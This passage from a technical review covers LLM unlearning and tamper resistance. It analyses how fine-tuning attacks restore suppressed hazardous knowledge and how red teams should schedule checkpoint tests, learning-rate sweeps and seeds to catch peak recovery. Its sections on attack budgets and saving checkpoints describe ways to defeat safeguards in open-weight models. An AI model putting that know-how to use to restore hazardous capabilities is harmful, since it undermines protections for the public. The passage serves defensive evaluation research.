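| NPO | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.402 | 0.300 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.269 | 0.499 | 0.144 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 111.3 | 2.083 | 0.408 | 0.059 |

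The reference was much closer to the original than either pruned model was, yet it regained the least knowledge. It could be this close because these models learn about the invented authors during brief fine-tuning, so leaving some of them out changes the weights very little. A model can therefore lack the knowledge and still be close to the original. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the original and the reference shared only their random starting weights.

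### Which weights moved

The third column of the table contains Chen and colleagues' alternative to distance, the forget–retain alignment gap. It measures whether unlearning changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. For a weight W, let x_f and x_r be the typical size of its input on forget-set and retain-set text. Its importance to each set is

F = |W| · x_f / x_r and R = |W| · x_r / x_f

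With D for the list of squared changes to all the weights, the gap is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Suppose two weights each have size 1. The first has an input of 3 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second has the reverse. Then F is (3, 1/3) and R is (1/3, 3). If unlearning changes only the first weight, the two cosines are 0.99 and 0.11, and the gap is 0.88. If it changes both equally, the cosines are equal, so the gap is zero. Doubling the size of the edit changes none of these values.

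As with the survival filter, edits that retain-set training does not change should last. This is less certain when later training includes the forget set, so Chen and colleagues tested the gap under that harder condition. Across 30 models that kept reasonable utility, the gap's rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models from their own pruning method, which they designed on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

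The 30 models came from five unlearning methods, so they are far from independent. The gap mainly separates pruning from methods that change nearly every weight, which all score close to zero. In the table, the gap ranks NPO below RMU, although the NPO model regained less than half as much as the RMU model. The result also depends on the measure of importance. When Chen and colleagues substituted Fisher information, a common alternative based on squared gradients, the correlation on a subset of 15 models went from −0.92 to +0.57.

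Pruned models at almost the same distance provide better evidence that the choice of weights matters. Extraction strength rose by 0.173 after selective pruning (distance 86) and by 0.079 after forget–retain pruning (distance 89). The forget–retain model also had lower utility, at 0.483 against 0.539, which might account for some of the difference.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for internal representations. Existing unlearning methods mostly alter the dominant directions in these representations, and relearning reverses those changes more easily than changes to minor directions. The paper's method targets the minor directions and reduces the recovery of unlearned knowledge.

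A predictor can also reflect how much accuracy there is to recover. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, a measure of structural change on the forgotten topics had a rank correlation of +0.65 with the accuracy regained across 11 models. The correlation was positive partly because some models had barely changed and so had nothing to regain.

### Connectivity in language models

Barriers are much less useful for predicting recovery in language models than in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. Chen and colleagues measured the forget-set barrier between the original model and each of 42 models produced by GradDiff, NPO, RMU and their own pruning method. It was always zero, although the models differed greatly in how much knowledge they regained. Only selective pruning produced barriers, and it was not the method that best resisted recovery.

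*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* mostly tests instead whether two unlearned models connect to each other. Here a good path needs low loss on the retain set and high loss on the forget set throughout. Such paths were common, but the barriers shrank as the forget set grew, partly because unlearning worked less well, and two models that have both failed to forget can be very well connected. For a one-billion-weight model on TOFU, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 when the forget set covered 1% of the authors to 2.9 when it covered 10%.

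The study also tested straight-line paths between unlearned models and retrained ones. Most methods showed no smooth connection on measures of forgetting; NPO was the exception. But NPO models still regain a good deal of knowledge in relearning experiments, so a smooth connection to the retrained model doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning.

Interpolated models on the line from the original to the unlearned model often behaved much like the original over a long stretch and then forgot quickly. This is another reason, besides the basin-like landscape of large models, that a small movement back toward the original could restore a great deal of the suppressed knowledge.

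### Sharpness around the unlearned model

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, examine how the unlearned model responds to small changes in its weights. If a small change can bring the forgotten answers back, relearning should be quick. They therefore use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights where the loss stays low under slight changes.

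Let ℓ be the unlearning loss, which is low when the model fails on the forget set. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that most increases ℓ, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this minimises

ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖

The second term penalises steep slopes, so SAM favours places where a small step undoes little of the unlearning.

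Fan and colleagues combined NPO with SAM and with other ways of smoothing the loss. They then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on 20 examples from the forget set and measured accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, averaged over five random choices of relearning data.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning (%) | After 1 epoch (%) | After 2 epochs (%) | After 3 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 60 | 63 |
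| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 37 | 41 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 39 | 57 |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 41 | 48 |

Smoothing slowed recovery in every case, but accuracy was still rising when the runs ended. Weight averaging looked as good as SAM after one epoch but was 16 points worse after three. More data also weakened the protection. With 60 examples and one epoch, the SAM model reached 55% accuracy.

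These experiments show that flattening the loss can delay relearning. Fan and colleagues plot the loss landscapes but don't report a correlation between sharpness and recovery, so the results don't establish that measured sharpness predicts recovery across methods. The plots also use random directions, whereas relearning follows the gradient, and the loss can be steep in that direction even if it is flat in most others.

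Other results are mixed. In image classifiers, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that a variant of SAM reduced the rise in forget-set accuracy from 13.1 to 8.3 points for one unlearning method, but only from 8.6 to 8.5 for another. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that a model trained using NPO with SAM can lose nearly all its performance on retained material if unlearning runs too long. Fan and colleagues' own model, however, scored 42% on MMLU, only slightly below the 44% for plain NPO.

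### What connectivity can say about a peak

A barrier is measured along one line between two fixed models, but later fine-tuning starts at the unlearned model and moves in a direction that depends on the new data. Suppose the retain-set loss is 0.30 at the unlearned model, 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.20 at the original. The barrier is zero, and the downward slope moves the model back towards the original. If all three losses are 0.20, the barrier is also zero, but there is no slope along that line to move the model back. A high barrier doesn't prevent recovery either, because training can follow a curve around it.

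For recovery to peak, the fine-tuning route must enter a region where the model can produce the old answers and then leave it. Chen and colleagues' longest test, which fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets for up to ten epochs, shows only the route entering such a region. Extraction strength was higher at each of the five measurements for every method, as expected when the training data contain the answers.

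They did find a peak when they varied the learning rate instead of the length of training. After one epoch, extraction strength in an RMU model was 0.05 at the lowest rate, 0.61 at a middle rate and 0.13 at the highest. Utility fell from 0.59 at the middle rate to 0.45 at the highest, so general damage to the model probably explains much of the drop in extraction strength.

A future study could examine the route directly by testing lines from the checkpoints of later fine-tuning. Siddiqui and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and the mode-connectivity study drew lines between models that had not yet gone through relearning.

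The experimenter would save checkpoints before, near and well after the peak, and measure forget-set performance at each. Testing mixtures of neighbouring checkpoints could reveal a peak that fell between them. The experimenter would then mix increasing shares of the original model into each checkpoint, and record the smallest share that brings normalised recovery to a fixed level, such as 0.8. Multiplying this share by the checkpoint's distance from the original gives a restoring distance.

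Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checkpoint at the peak lies 10 units from the original model and must move 5% of the way back to restore the knowledge, a restoring distance of 0.5 units. A later checkpoint lies 12 units away and has lost half of the recovery seen at the peak. If it also has to move only 5% of the way back, or 0.6 units, the model has probably lost access to knowledge that is still largely intact. If it has to move 40%, or 4.8 units, the knowledge has more likely eroded.

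Mixing in a large enough share of the original model's weights will restore the knowledge in any model, because those weights contain it. A reference model retrained without the knowledge should therefore go through the same fine-tuning and mixing. The result would be evidence of surviving traces only if the suppressed model regained the knowledge at a clearly shorter distance toward the original than the reference did.

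Mixing can also improve a model for unrelated reasons. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) found that some mixtures had a lower loss than both of the models mixed. Kiss and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers separately and matched their neurons. Mixing 10% of one into the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average, and by about 1.5 points after they deleted 95% of the weights. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no such gain, so a random direction would be an inadequate control. Unlearned models may be damaged too, so each mixture should also be tested on unrelated material.

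## How long should a red team fine-tune, and when should it test?

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. If the system is a language model with suppressed knowledge, the team has to decide how long to fine-tune it and when to test it. Both choices matter if recovery peaks and then fades. The invented curve that combined a fast return with a slow loss peaks at 0.70 near step 182. A test at step 200 would measure 0.69, but a single test at step 2,000 would measure 0.37, little more than half of what an attacker could have recovered.

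An attacker who has the weights can save copies during training, try a few questions on each and keep the one that recovers the most. The team therefore needs to measure the highest recovery reached at any point in training to assess the risk from deliberate attack. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes will stop for reasons unrelated to the suppressed knowledge, so the team also needs to test at ordinary stopping points to assess the risk of accidental recovery.

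### What an attack budget contains

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for the size of an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures. Steps are the easiest to report, but one step may process one example or more than a hundred.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attacks with those in ten earlier papers that tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge in models with at least a billion weights. The table gives some of its figures, plus Zloczower and colleagues' attack on safety training.

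| Study | Unique examples | Examples per step | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 | 8 | 3,375 | 27,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
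| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The last column multiplies steps by examples per step. For the earlier biology papers it is an upper estimate, because the maximum values in a row may come from different experiments. Even so, the papers rank differently by examples than by steps. Qian and colleagues trained for almost three times as many steps as the team behind TAR, the defence that trains against simulated attacks, but processed less than a tenth as many examples.

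In four of the ten earlier papers, fine-tuning stopped at 20 steps or fewer. The longest run in any of the ten was 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

A red team's budget should list the number of unique examples separately, because repeating a small dataset can cause overfitting that makes the recovery curve fall. The number of unique examples may also be what limits real attackers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost, but would struggle to get good training data. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A red team that trains on the whole forget set may therefore be simulating an unusually well-supplied attacker, although nobody has measured how the effort put into an attack's data affects its success.

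The type of data also matters. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with Wikipedia text instead of biology papers. Hazardous knowledge quickly returned in models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations for hazardous text much as RMU does. That knowledge did not appear in models pretrained without the hazardous documents.

The remaining dimensions are the learning rate, the number of configurations the attacker tries, and the number of checkpoints the evaluator tests. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured the effect of trying more configurations of attacks that need no fine-tuning. They counted a harmful prompt as answered if any configuration got an answer. Twenty configurations chosen at random achieved on average 60% of the success of the full set of 96, and ten chosen for their success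 on separate prompts achieved 85%. If a team reports only its best result, readers will find it hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the team made and how it chose them.

### Current practice

The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times on each model, always with the same learning rate. Two runs changed all the weights, and two used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead. The published curves show the average and spread of the four runs, but a real attacker would keep the best run.

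These attacks mainly tested data filtering. The filtered models had seen little of the hazardous material in pretraining, so they resemble a retrained reference more than a model with suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models resisted far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining, but conceded that 10,000 steps is still not a large attack.

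*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried many settings instead of training for a long time. It tested whether 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights would keep refusing harmful requests under nine attacks, eight of which involve fine-tuning. Each combination of model and fine-tuning attack got 40 trials. A search program chose each trial's learning rate (0.000001 to 0.001), number of steps (16 to 1,024), learning-rate schedule and prompt format based on the results of earlier trials.

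They then discarded every trial that had lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value, and reported the most harmful result from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Without the accuracy limit, the selected result for one attack on Qwen3-8B was a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

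This design can find a good length for an attack, but it doesn't trace a recovery curve, because Hossain and colleagues tested each model only at the end of its trial.

They also tried a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After they tuned the settings of the defence Booster to resist it, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weak attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defences in this test had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. The two attacks use different data as well as different numbers of steps, so the extra steps alone can't explain the higher scores.

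Few developers publish adversarial fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running them before release. Research on fine-tuning with harmless data also mostly uses short runs. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which examines how such fine-tuning weakens safety training, gives its main results at step 300. It extends selected runs to 1,000 steps to check whether the damage lasts, which is sensible for any recovery experiment.

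### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps

Casper and colleagues observed that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best defences have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders tested them. Hossain and colleagues repeat this observation but give both figures in steps.

The gap looks larger than the evidence supports because one figure is in examples and the other is in steps. At 128 examples per step, 500 steps process 64,000 examples, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack.

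TAR provides better evidence for a gap. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) claimed that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and assumed an attacker limited to around 500. They tested it with up to 26 attacks that varied the learning rate, schedule, optimiser and batch size, and added new attacks when they found ones that broke earlier versions of the defence. Qi and colleagues still broke it just by repeating three of the published attacks with new random seeds, so the original evaluation needed more repeats rather than longer attacks.

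### When a long run contains a shorter one

A 2,000-step run includes a 200-step attack only if the experimenter saved the model at step 200 and the shorter attack would have used the same learning rate at every step up to that point. Most learning rate schedules depend on the planned length of the run, so the second condition usually fails.

Zloczower and colleagues warn about this in their own results. Their learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, then fell along a cosine curve until step 3,375. We can estimate the effect by adding up the learning rates of all the steps so far, measured in units of the peak rate. During a warm-up of *w* steps, the total after *t* steps is about

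t² / (2w)

A run planned for only *t* steps with the same kind of schedule would average half the peak learning rate, for a total of t/2. That is w/t times the long run's total at step *t*, or about 3 times as much at step 104 and about 10 times as much at step 33. A defence that looks strong at those checkpoints might therefore fail against a short attack with its own schedule.

A constant learning rate after a brief warm-up of fixed length avoids most of this problem, because each checkpoint is then where a shorter constant-rate run would have ended. It doesn't cover short runs that end with a falling rate, which can matter because loss often drops fastest in that phase. The team can cover these by copying each checkpoint it wants to test and training the copy a little longer while the rate falls to zero. If each copy's extra training lasts a fifth as long as the run so far, doing this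 at every doubling of the step count adds about 40% to the training compute.

### A schedule for testing

The red team should test the model at release, before any fine-tuning, and then at roughly doubling intervals. Recovery can be very fast at first, so early tests need to be close together, while later ones can be further apart. Zloczower and colleagues spaced their checkpoints somewhat more closely, with each coming about 1.5 times as late as the one before.

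Testing at regular intervals works less well than doubling the step number between tests. If tests ran every 100 steps, the first would come at step 100, but in the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, recovery had already peaked and halved by step 60. Regular testing would also require 100 tests after release over 10,000 steps, compared with 15 for doubling from step 1 and adding a final test at the end.

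On the invented curve, tests at doubling intervals would give these readings.

| Step | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.55 |
| 128 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.68 |
| 512 | 0.60 |
| 1,024 | 0.48 |
| 2,048 | 0.36 |

The highest reading is within 0.02 of the true peak. The team could then test a few more checkpoints between steps 128 and 512, but on a curve this smooth the gain would be smaller than the noise in most tests. Extra readings matter more when the peak is sharp, as it seems to have been in the TOFU experiment. Saving a checkpoint takes much less time than testing it, so the team can save many more than it plans to test, then go back and test those around the highest reading. It should use one set of questions to choose the peak checkpoint and another to score it.

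Very early tests can't replace later ones. While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found that one way of training the defence sharply raised the attacker's loss for the first few steps of fine-tuning but left it low afterwards. A test limited to those steps would have made a weak defence look excellent.

A red team should repeat the whole schedule at several learning rates, because the best rate for an attack is hard to guess. The RMU model that Chen and colleagues tested recovered far more at a middle rate than at a lower or higher one. Lower rates also need longer runs, because recovery is likely to peak later.

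The team also needs to test capability at each checkpoint, so that it can apply a limit like TamperBench's to every point on the curve and find the highest recovery in a model that still works. In the VAA run on Qwen3, capability had fallen 44% from its starting value by the end, so a 10% limit would exclude that endpoint but might or might not exclude the peak.

Such a limit needs a large test set. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% relative loss is 4.5 points, or about two standard errors of a single score. The TAR model started at only 18%, so its limit was 1.8 points, barely more than one standard error. Random error could easily change whether a borderline attack on that model counted.

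The red team should repeat the most successful settings with several random seeds and report each run as well as the average. Even if only one seed in five breaks the safeguard, an attacker can still succeed by trying several.

### When to stop

In 2019 guidelines for evaluating attacks on image classifiers, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers proposed a simple check. The evaluator plots the attack's success against its length and confirms that doubling the length doesn't increase success. They pointed out that most real attackers who can run 100 iterations could also run 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues apply the same check to fine-tuning.

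A peaked curve can pass this check even if the evaluator has missed the peak. On the invented curve, recovery is 0.48 at step 1,000 and 0.37 at step 2,000. Doubling the number of steps didn't increase recovery, but both readings are far below the peak. The check works only if the evaluator tests often enough to find the peak and compares the new reading with the highest one so far.

This suggests a stopping rule for models that show some recovery. If the latest reading is the highest, or the curve is still rising, the team doubles the run's length. It stops after two doublings in a row without a new high. On the invented curve, the highest reading comes at step 256, so the run would end at step 1,024.

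The rule doesn't work for a curve that has stayed near zero, because recovery may just be delayed, as it was for one pair of names in the toy experiment by Hu and colleagues. Flat runs should therefore continue to a maximum length that the team sets in advance, as long as the model is learning the new data.

If the training data contain the forgotten answers, a reference model retrained without that knowledge can also help set the maximum length of the run. Once the reference scores as well as the original model under the same training, a longer run can't show whether the unlearned model is recovering knowledge or learning it afresh. It can still show how much training an attacker would need to obtain a dangerous model, since an attacker has no reason to care about that difference.

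### Many short runs or one long run

Frequent testing can cost as much as training. Zloczower and colleagues trained 96 models across all their experiments, including extra undefended models, for 3,375 steps each, or about 2.6 million examples processed. They tested 2,016 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts each, producing about two million written answers to score. A red team can save money by using a small multiple-choice test at every checkpoint and collecting the full set of written answers only for the released model, the peak in recovered knowledge and the final checkpoint.

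A red team can use its training budget for one long run or for many shorter, varied ones. The six run lengths in TamperBench average 333 steps, so 40 trials would take about 13,300 steps if the search chose each length equally often. That is close to the 10,000 steps of a single long attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and both used 16 examples per step.

Short runs are the better use of that budget when success depends on finding the right settings. If 5% of configurations break a safeguard within 250 steps, 40 random configurations have an 87% chance of including at least one that does, while a single run of 10,000 steps may use a configuration that never works. Most published defences fail within a few hundred steps of some attack, which is a reason to try many configurations. But if recovery starts only after step 1,000, all 40 short runs will miss it.

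A team can divide its budget to cover both cases. For example, it might train 20 configurations for 256 steps, extend four of them to 1,024 steps, and extend one of those to 4,096. This takes 11,264 steps in total, about the same as the long attack. The runs need a learning-rate schedule that allows them to be extended, such as a constant rate after warm-up.

Extending only the runs with the highest recovery at step 256 would drop every run that recovers slowly at first. Two of the four extended runs could be the ones whose curves are rising fastest, and the other two could be a random pick from the flat ones. If none of the four is still rising at step 1,024, the longest run should go to a flat one, because a curve that has already peaked is less likely to rise later.

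## What can a claim of tamper resistance establish?

No test can show that a safeguard survives every change to a model's weights, because anyone with enough data and computing power could teach the model the missing knowledge from scratch. When Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, they therefore ruled out attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. This limits the budgets worth testing, but the limit is far above the roughly 500 steps they assumed.

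Later papers have used other attacks, threat models and metrics, and Hossain and colleagues see this as a crisis for the field. Two models described as resistant may have passed different tests, so a useful claim has to list the test conditions.

### A precise claim

Let A be a named set of attacks, each with its own data, learning rate, schedule and random seed, and let T be the largest number of steps. Write R_a(t) for normalised recovery after t steps of attack *a*, and C_a(t) for the model's general capability at that point. F_a(t) is the score of the retrained reference under the same attack, on the same scale as R. The full claim is that

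R_a(t) ≤ ε and R_a(t) − F_a(t) ≤ δ

for every attack in A and every t up to T at which C_a(t) ≥ c.

For example, a developer might claim that under 40 listed attacks of up to 4,096 steps, no checkpoint that kept 90% of the model's capability had a recovery above 0.20, or more than 0.05 above the reference.

The limit ε applies to all the knowledge the attacker ends up with, whether the model retained it or learned it from the attacker's data, while δ applies only to what came from traces in the weights. If the attack data contain the answers, even the reference may reach 0.9. An unlearned model is then unlikely to stay below an ε of 0.20, but it could still satisfy δ if the knowledge was truly erased.

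The capability floor *c* makes a claim easier to satisfy, because results from badly damaged models no longer count. A developer who sets one should explain the choice.

The claim must also name the test, because a stricter test can reveal much more knowledge in the same model. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without three other questions and answers before it. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. Compared with asking each question once, this method raised measured accuracy by 31 points for the original Llama 3.2 model and by up to 43 points for unlearned ones.

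The number of test questions limits how low ε can be. A model that would answer 5% of such questions correctly still has about a 5% chance of getting 60 randomly chosen ones all wrong, so a score of zero can't support an ε much below 5%. Taking the highest of many noisy readings tends to overstate the peak, but overstating it is the more cautious error here.

A developer can test a model against every attack on a short list, but can only predict how it will respond to attacks that aren't on the list. Repeated attacks on TAR showed that even rerunning an attack with a new random seed counts as a new attack.

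### What weaker claims leave open

Most published claims of tamper resistance are less complete than this. The hypothetical curve, in which suppressed knowledge returns quickly and then fades slowly, shows how much each shorter form of the claim can miss.

| What the developer reports | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery at step 2,000 | 0.37 | The peak of 0.70 near step 182 |
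| Average over the last 50 steps | 0.37 | The same peak |
| Time to reach a recovery of 0.5 | 54 steps | How high recovery goes and how long it lasts |
| Recovery at step 2,000, at one learning rate | 0.37 | Recovery of 0.74 at a quarter of that rate |

Measuring the time to a threshold is more informative when the model never reaches the threshold. If the evaluator tested often enough, that result shows that the model's peak score was below the threshold.

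A low endpoint can't limit the peak unless one also knows how fast recovery can change. If recovery never moves by more than *v* per step, then between two checkpoints Δ steps apart, with readings R₁ and R₂, it can't exceed

(R₁ + R₂)/2 + vΔ/2

In the TOFU experiment by Hu and colleagues, recovery fell by 20 percentage points in 30 steps, so *v* was at least 0.67 points per step. At that rate, if tests are 20 steps apart, a peak between two tests could be about 7 points above their average. If tests are 1,000 steps apart, the formula gives no useful limit. Nobody has measured how large *v* can get in general.

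Testing a defence at a single learning rate can make it look more resistant to tampering than it is. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it on data that include harmful examples. The paper reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that got a fully compliant answer. After an attack at the default learning rate of 0.00001, this share averaged 21% over three sets of prompts. It was 45% at double that learning rate, 64% at five times and 59% at ten times. Testing only the lowest and highest of these learning rates would have missed the worst result.

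With a small version of LoRA, the attack on PATCHER succeeded 0.7% of the time at the default learning rate and 61% at five times that rate. The low figure is little evidence of PATCHER's resistance, because the same attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. An attack's failure can count as evidence of resistance only if the attack works on an undefended or lightly defended model.

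### An attacker who keeps every checkpoint

A decline after the peak doesn't protect against someone who saved the model earlier. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so the 21 checkpoints that Zloczower and colleagues tested in each run would need about 340 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

To identify the best checkpoint, the attacker still needs questions with known answers. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge are public, so this isn't much of an obstacle. An attacker who couldn't check answers would have to guess which checkpoint to use, and average recovery over the run would then be a better guide to the risk than peak recovery.

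Peak recovery can also underestimate what an attacker can recover. If one checkpoint answers ten questions and another answers ten different ones, an attacker with both can get twenty answers. When the checkpoints' answers conflict, the attacker still needs a way to tell which is right. Evaluators could measure the upper limit by counting a question as recovered if any checkpoint answers it correctly, as Singh and colleagues do if any paraphrase of the question works.

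### Users who stop for other reasons

Companies that fine-tune a model for their own purposes could release it near its peak without knowing it. The risk depends on where they stop. If p(s) is the share of users who stop at step *s*, the share of released models with recovery above ε is

the sum of p(s) over all s with R(s) > ε

The invented curve is above 0.5 from step 54 to step 916. If 60% of users stopped fine-tuning in that range, those users' models would exceed 0.5, although a test at step 2,000 would measure only 0.37.

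Developers may also stop fine-tuning near the recovery peak more often than chance would predict. To avoid overfitting, they often stop when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. If overfitting also causes recovery to fall, as Hu and colleagues suspected on TOFU, this rule would stop training close to the peak.

For these users, a claim of tamper resistance should be about the probability of recovery, which an evaluator can test by sampling. If an evaluator draws 59 fine-tuning recipes at random from those that people actually use, and none leads to recovery above ε, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such recipes would. If people release a thousand fine-tuned versions of the model, nearly 50 of them could still show recovery above ε. A representative sample is hard to get because companies rarely publish their recipes.

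### Whether a brief peak matters

Arguably, evaluators should not worry much about a short peak. The model may be so damaged by then that its answers are useless, and someone looking for harmful help could use a less damaged model from another developer. A peak in a single noisy run might also not recur.

Damage to the model matters most for ordinary users, who would notice that their model had stopped working and not release it. It also matters when the safeguard is a refusal, because a damaged model gives less useful answers to harmful requests. It matters less when the safeguard is suppressing facts, because an attacker could take a few correct facts from the damaged model and use an undamaged one for everything else.

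The availability of other models is a reason to worry less about any recovery, including recovery that lasts, so it isn't a reason to discount peaks in particular. Noise is a good reason to repeat a run before relying on its peak, but an attacker needs only one successful run. It therefore makes sense to report the peak for suppressed knowledge both with and without a capability floor.

The published figures for the VAA run on Qwen3 don't include the model's capability when its harmfulness was highest, so we can't tell from them how useful the model was at that point.

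### JensUn after 1,000 steps

Singh and colleagues developed JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions on the forget set. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that can't grow without limit. For a word to which the model gives probability *q*, the size of the gradient is

q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q)

The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 2(1 − *q*). When *q* is 0.01, this is 1.98, compared with 0.05 for JensUn. JensUn therefore starts with small changes, which helps the model keep its other abilities.

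JensUn was tested on 100 questions about five historical subjects, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had learned these facts in pretraining. Under the strict test, it answered 76% of the questions correctly before JensUn was applied and none afterward.

In the hardest relearning test, they trained the model on the forgotten questions about two of the subjects and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model's accuracy on these 60 was also 76%, the final normalised recovery was about 0.2.

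That is strong resistance to an attack that uses part of the forget set, but the highest score came at the last checkpoint, so the test doesn't show where recovery stops. The difference between eight and nine correct answers is too small to distinguish a plateau from a slow rise. A rule that doubles the length of the run after each new high would have put the next test at step 2,000.

They also fine-tuned models for 600 steps on either 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions or the 400 questions in the retain set. The table shows, for each length of unlearning, how many of the 100 forgotten questions the models then answered.

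| Unlearning method | Unrelated data, 200 unlearning steps | Unrelated data, 400 unlearning steps | Retain set, 200 unlearning steps | Retain set, 400 unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 51 | 48 | 53 | 53 |
| RMU | 14 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| JensUn | 3 | 3 | 23 | 3 |

JensUn resisted fine-tuning on the retain set after 400 steps of unlearning, but after 200 steps it did no better than RMU. The claim of robustness therefore applies to the 400-step model, not to the method in general.

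Singh and colleagues chose 600 steps by searching for the length that made relearning strongest, which is better than picking one arbitrarily. But they used this length for all the models, and relearning might peak after a different number of steps in each. At 16 examples per step, each retain-set question came up about 24 times, enough for overfitting to affect the result. All these runs used a learning rate of 0.00001. They didn't try to preserve the models' general abilities during relearning, so some of the recovered answers might not count if models were required to keep a minimum level of general ability.

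The paper's title calls the forgetting "almost irreversible", which is more than these tests can establish. They show that the model answered at most 9 of 60 questions correctly at three checkpoints, up to 1,000 steps into training on two of the five subjects.

Resistance may not carry over to other data either. Singh and colleagues applied NPO with SAM, the smoothing method by Fan and colleagues, to their own historical questions. Accuracy was 15% after unlearning and rose to 58% after relearning.

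### LOCUS and delayed recovery

*Where, What, and How to Forget* makes a more modest claim for its method, LOCUS, which looks for the parts of a model that contribute most to a hazardous ability and edits about 1% of the weights there. One attack trained LoRA weights on 100 biosecurity examples for 100 steps at a single learning rate, with three random seeds. The normalised recovery below is calculated from the paper's average accuracies on WMDP.

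| Step | Gradient ascent, Qwen3-8B | LOCUS, Qwen3-8B | LOCUS, Gemma-3-4B | LOCUS, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

On Qwen3-8B, recovery rose above one half before step 10 after gradient ascent, and at about step 50 after LOCUS. LOCUS therefore made the attack take at least five times as long, but 50 steps of LoRA is still a very small attack. With ε set at 0.30, the LOCUS-treated model would pass at a budget of 25 steps and fail at 50.

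Accuracy was still recovering at step 100 in all three models. On Qwen3-8B, it rose by 7.2 points over the last 50 steps, ending 6.4 points below its original level. The paper therefore describes recovery in its relearning tests as "delayed rather than prevented". The LoRA results support that description up to 100 steps, but they don't show whether accuracy later levels off or falls.

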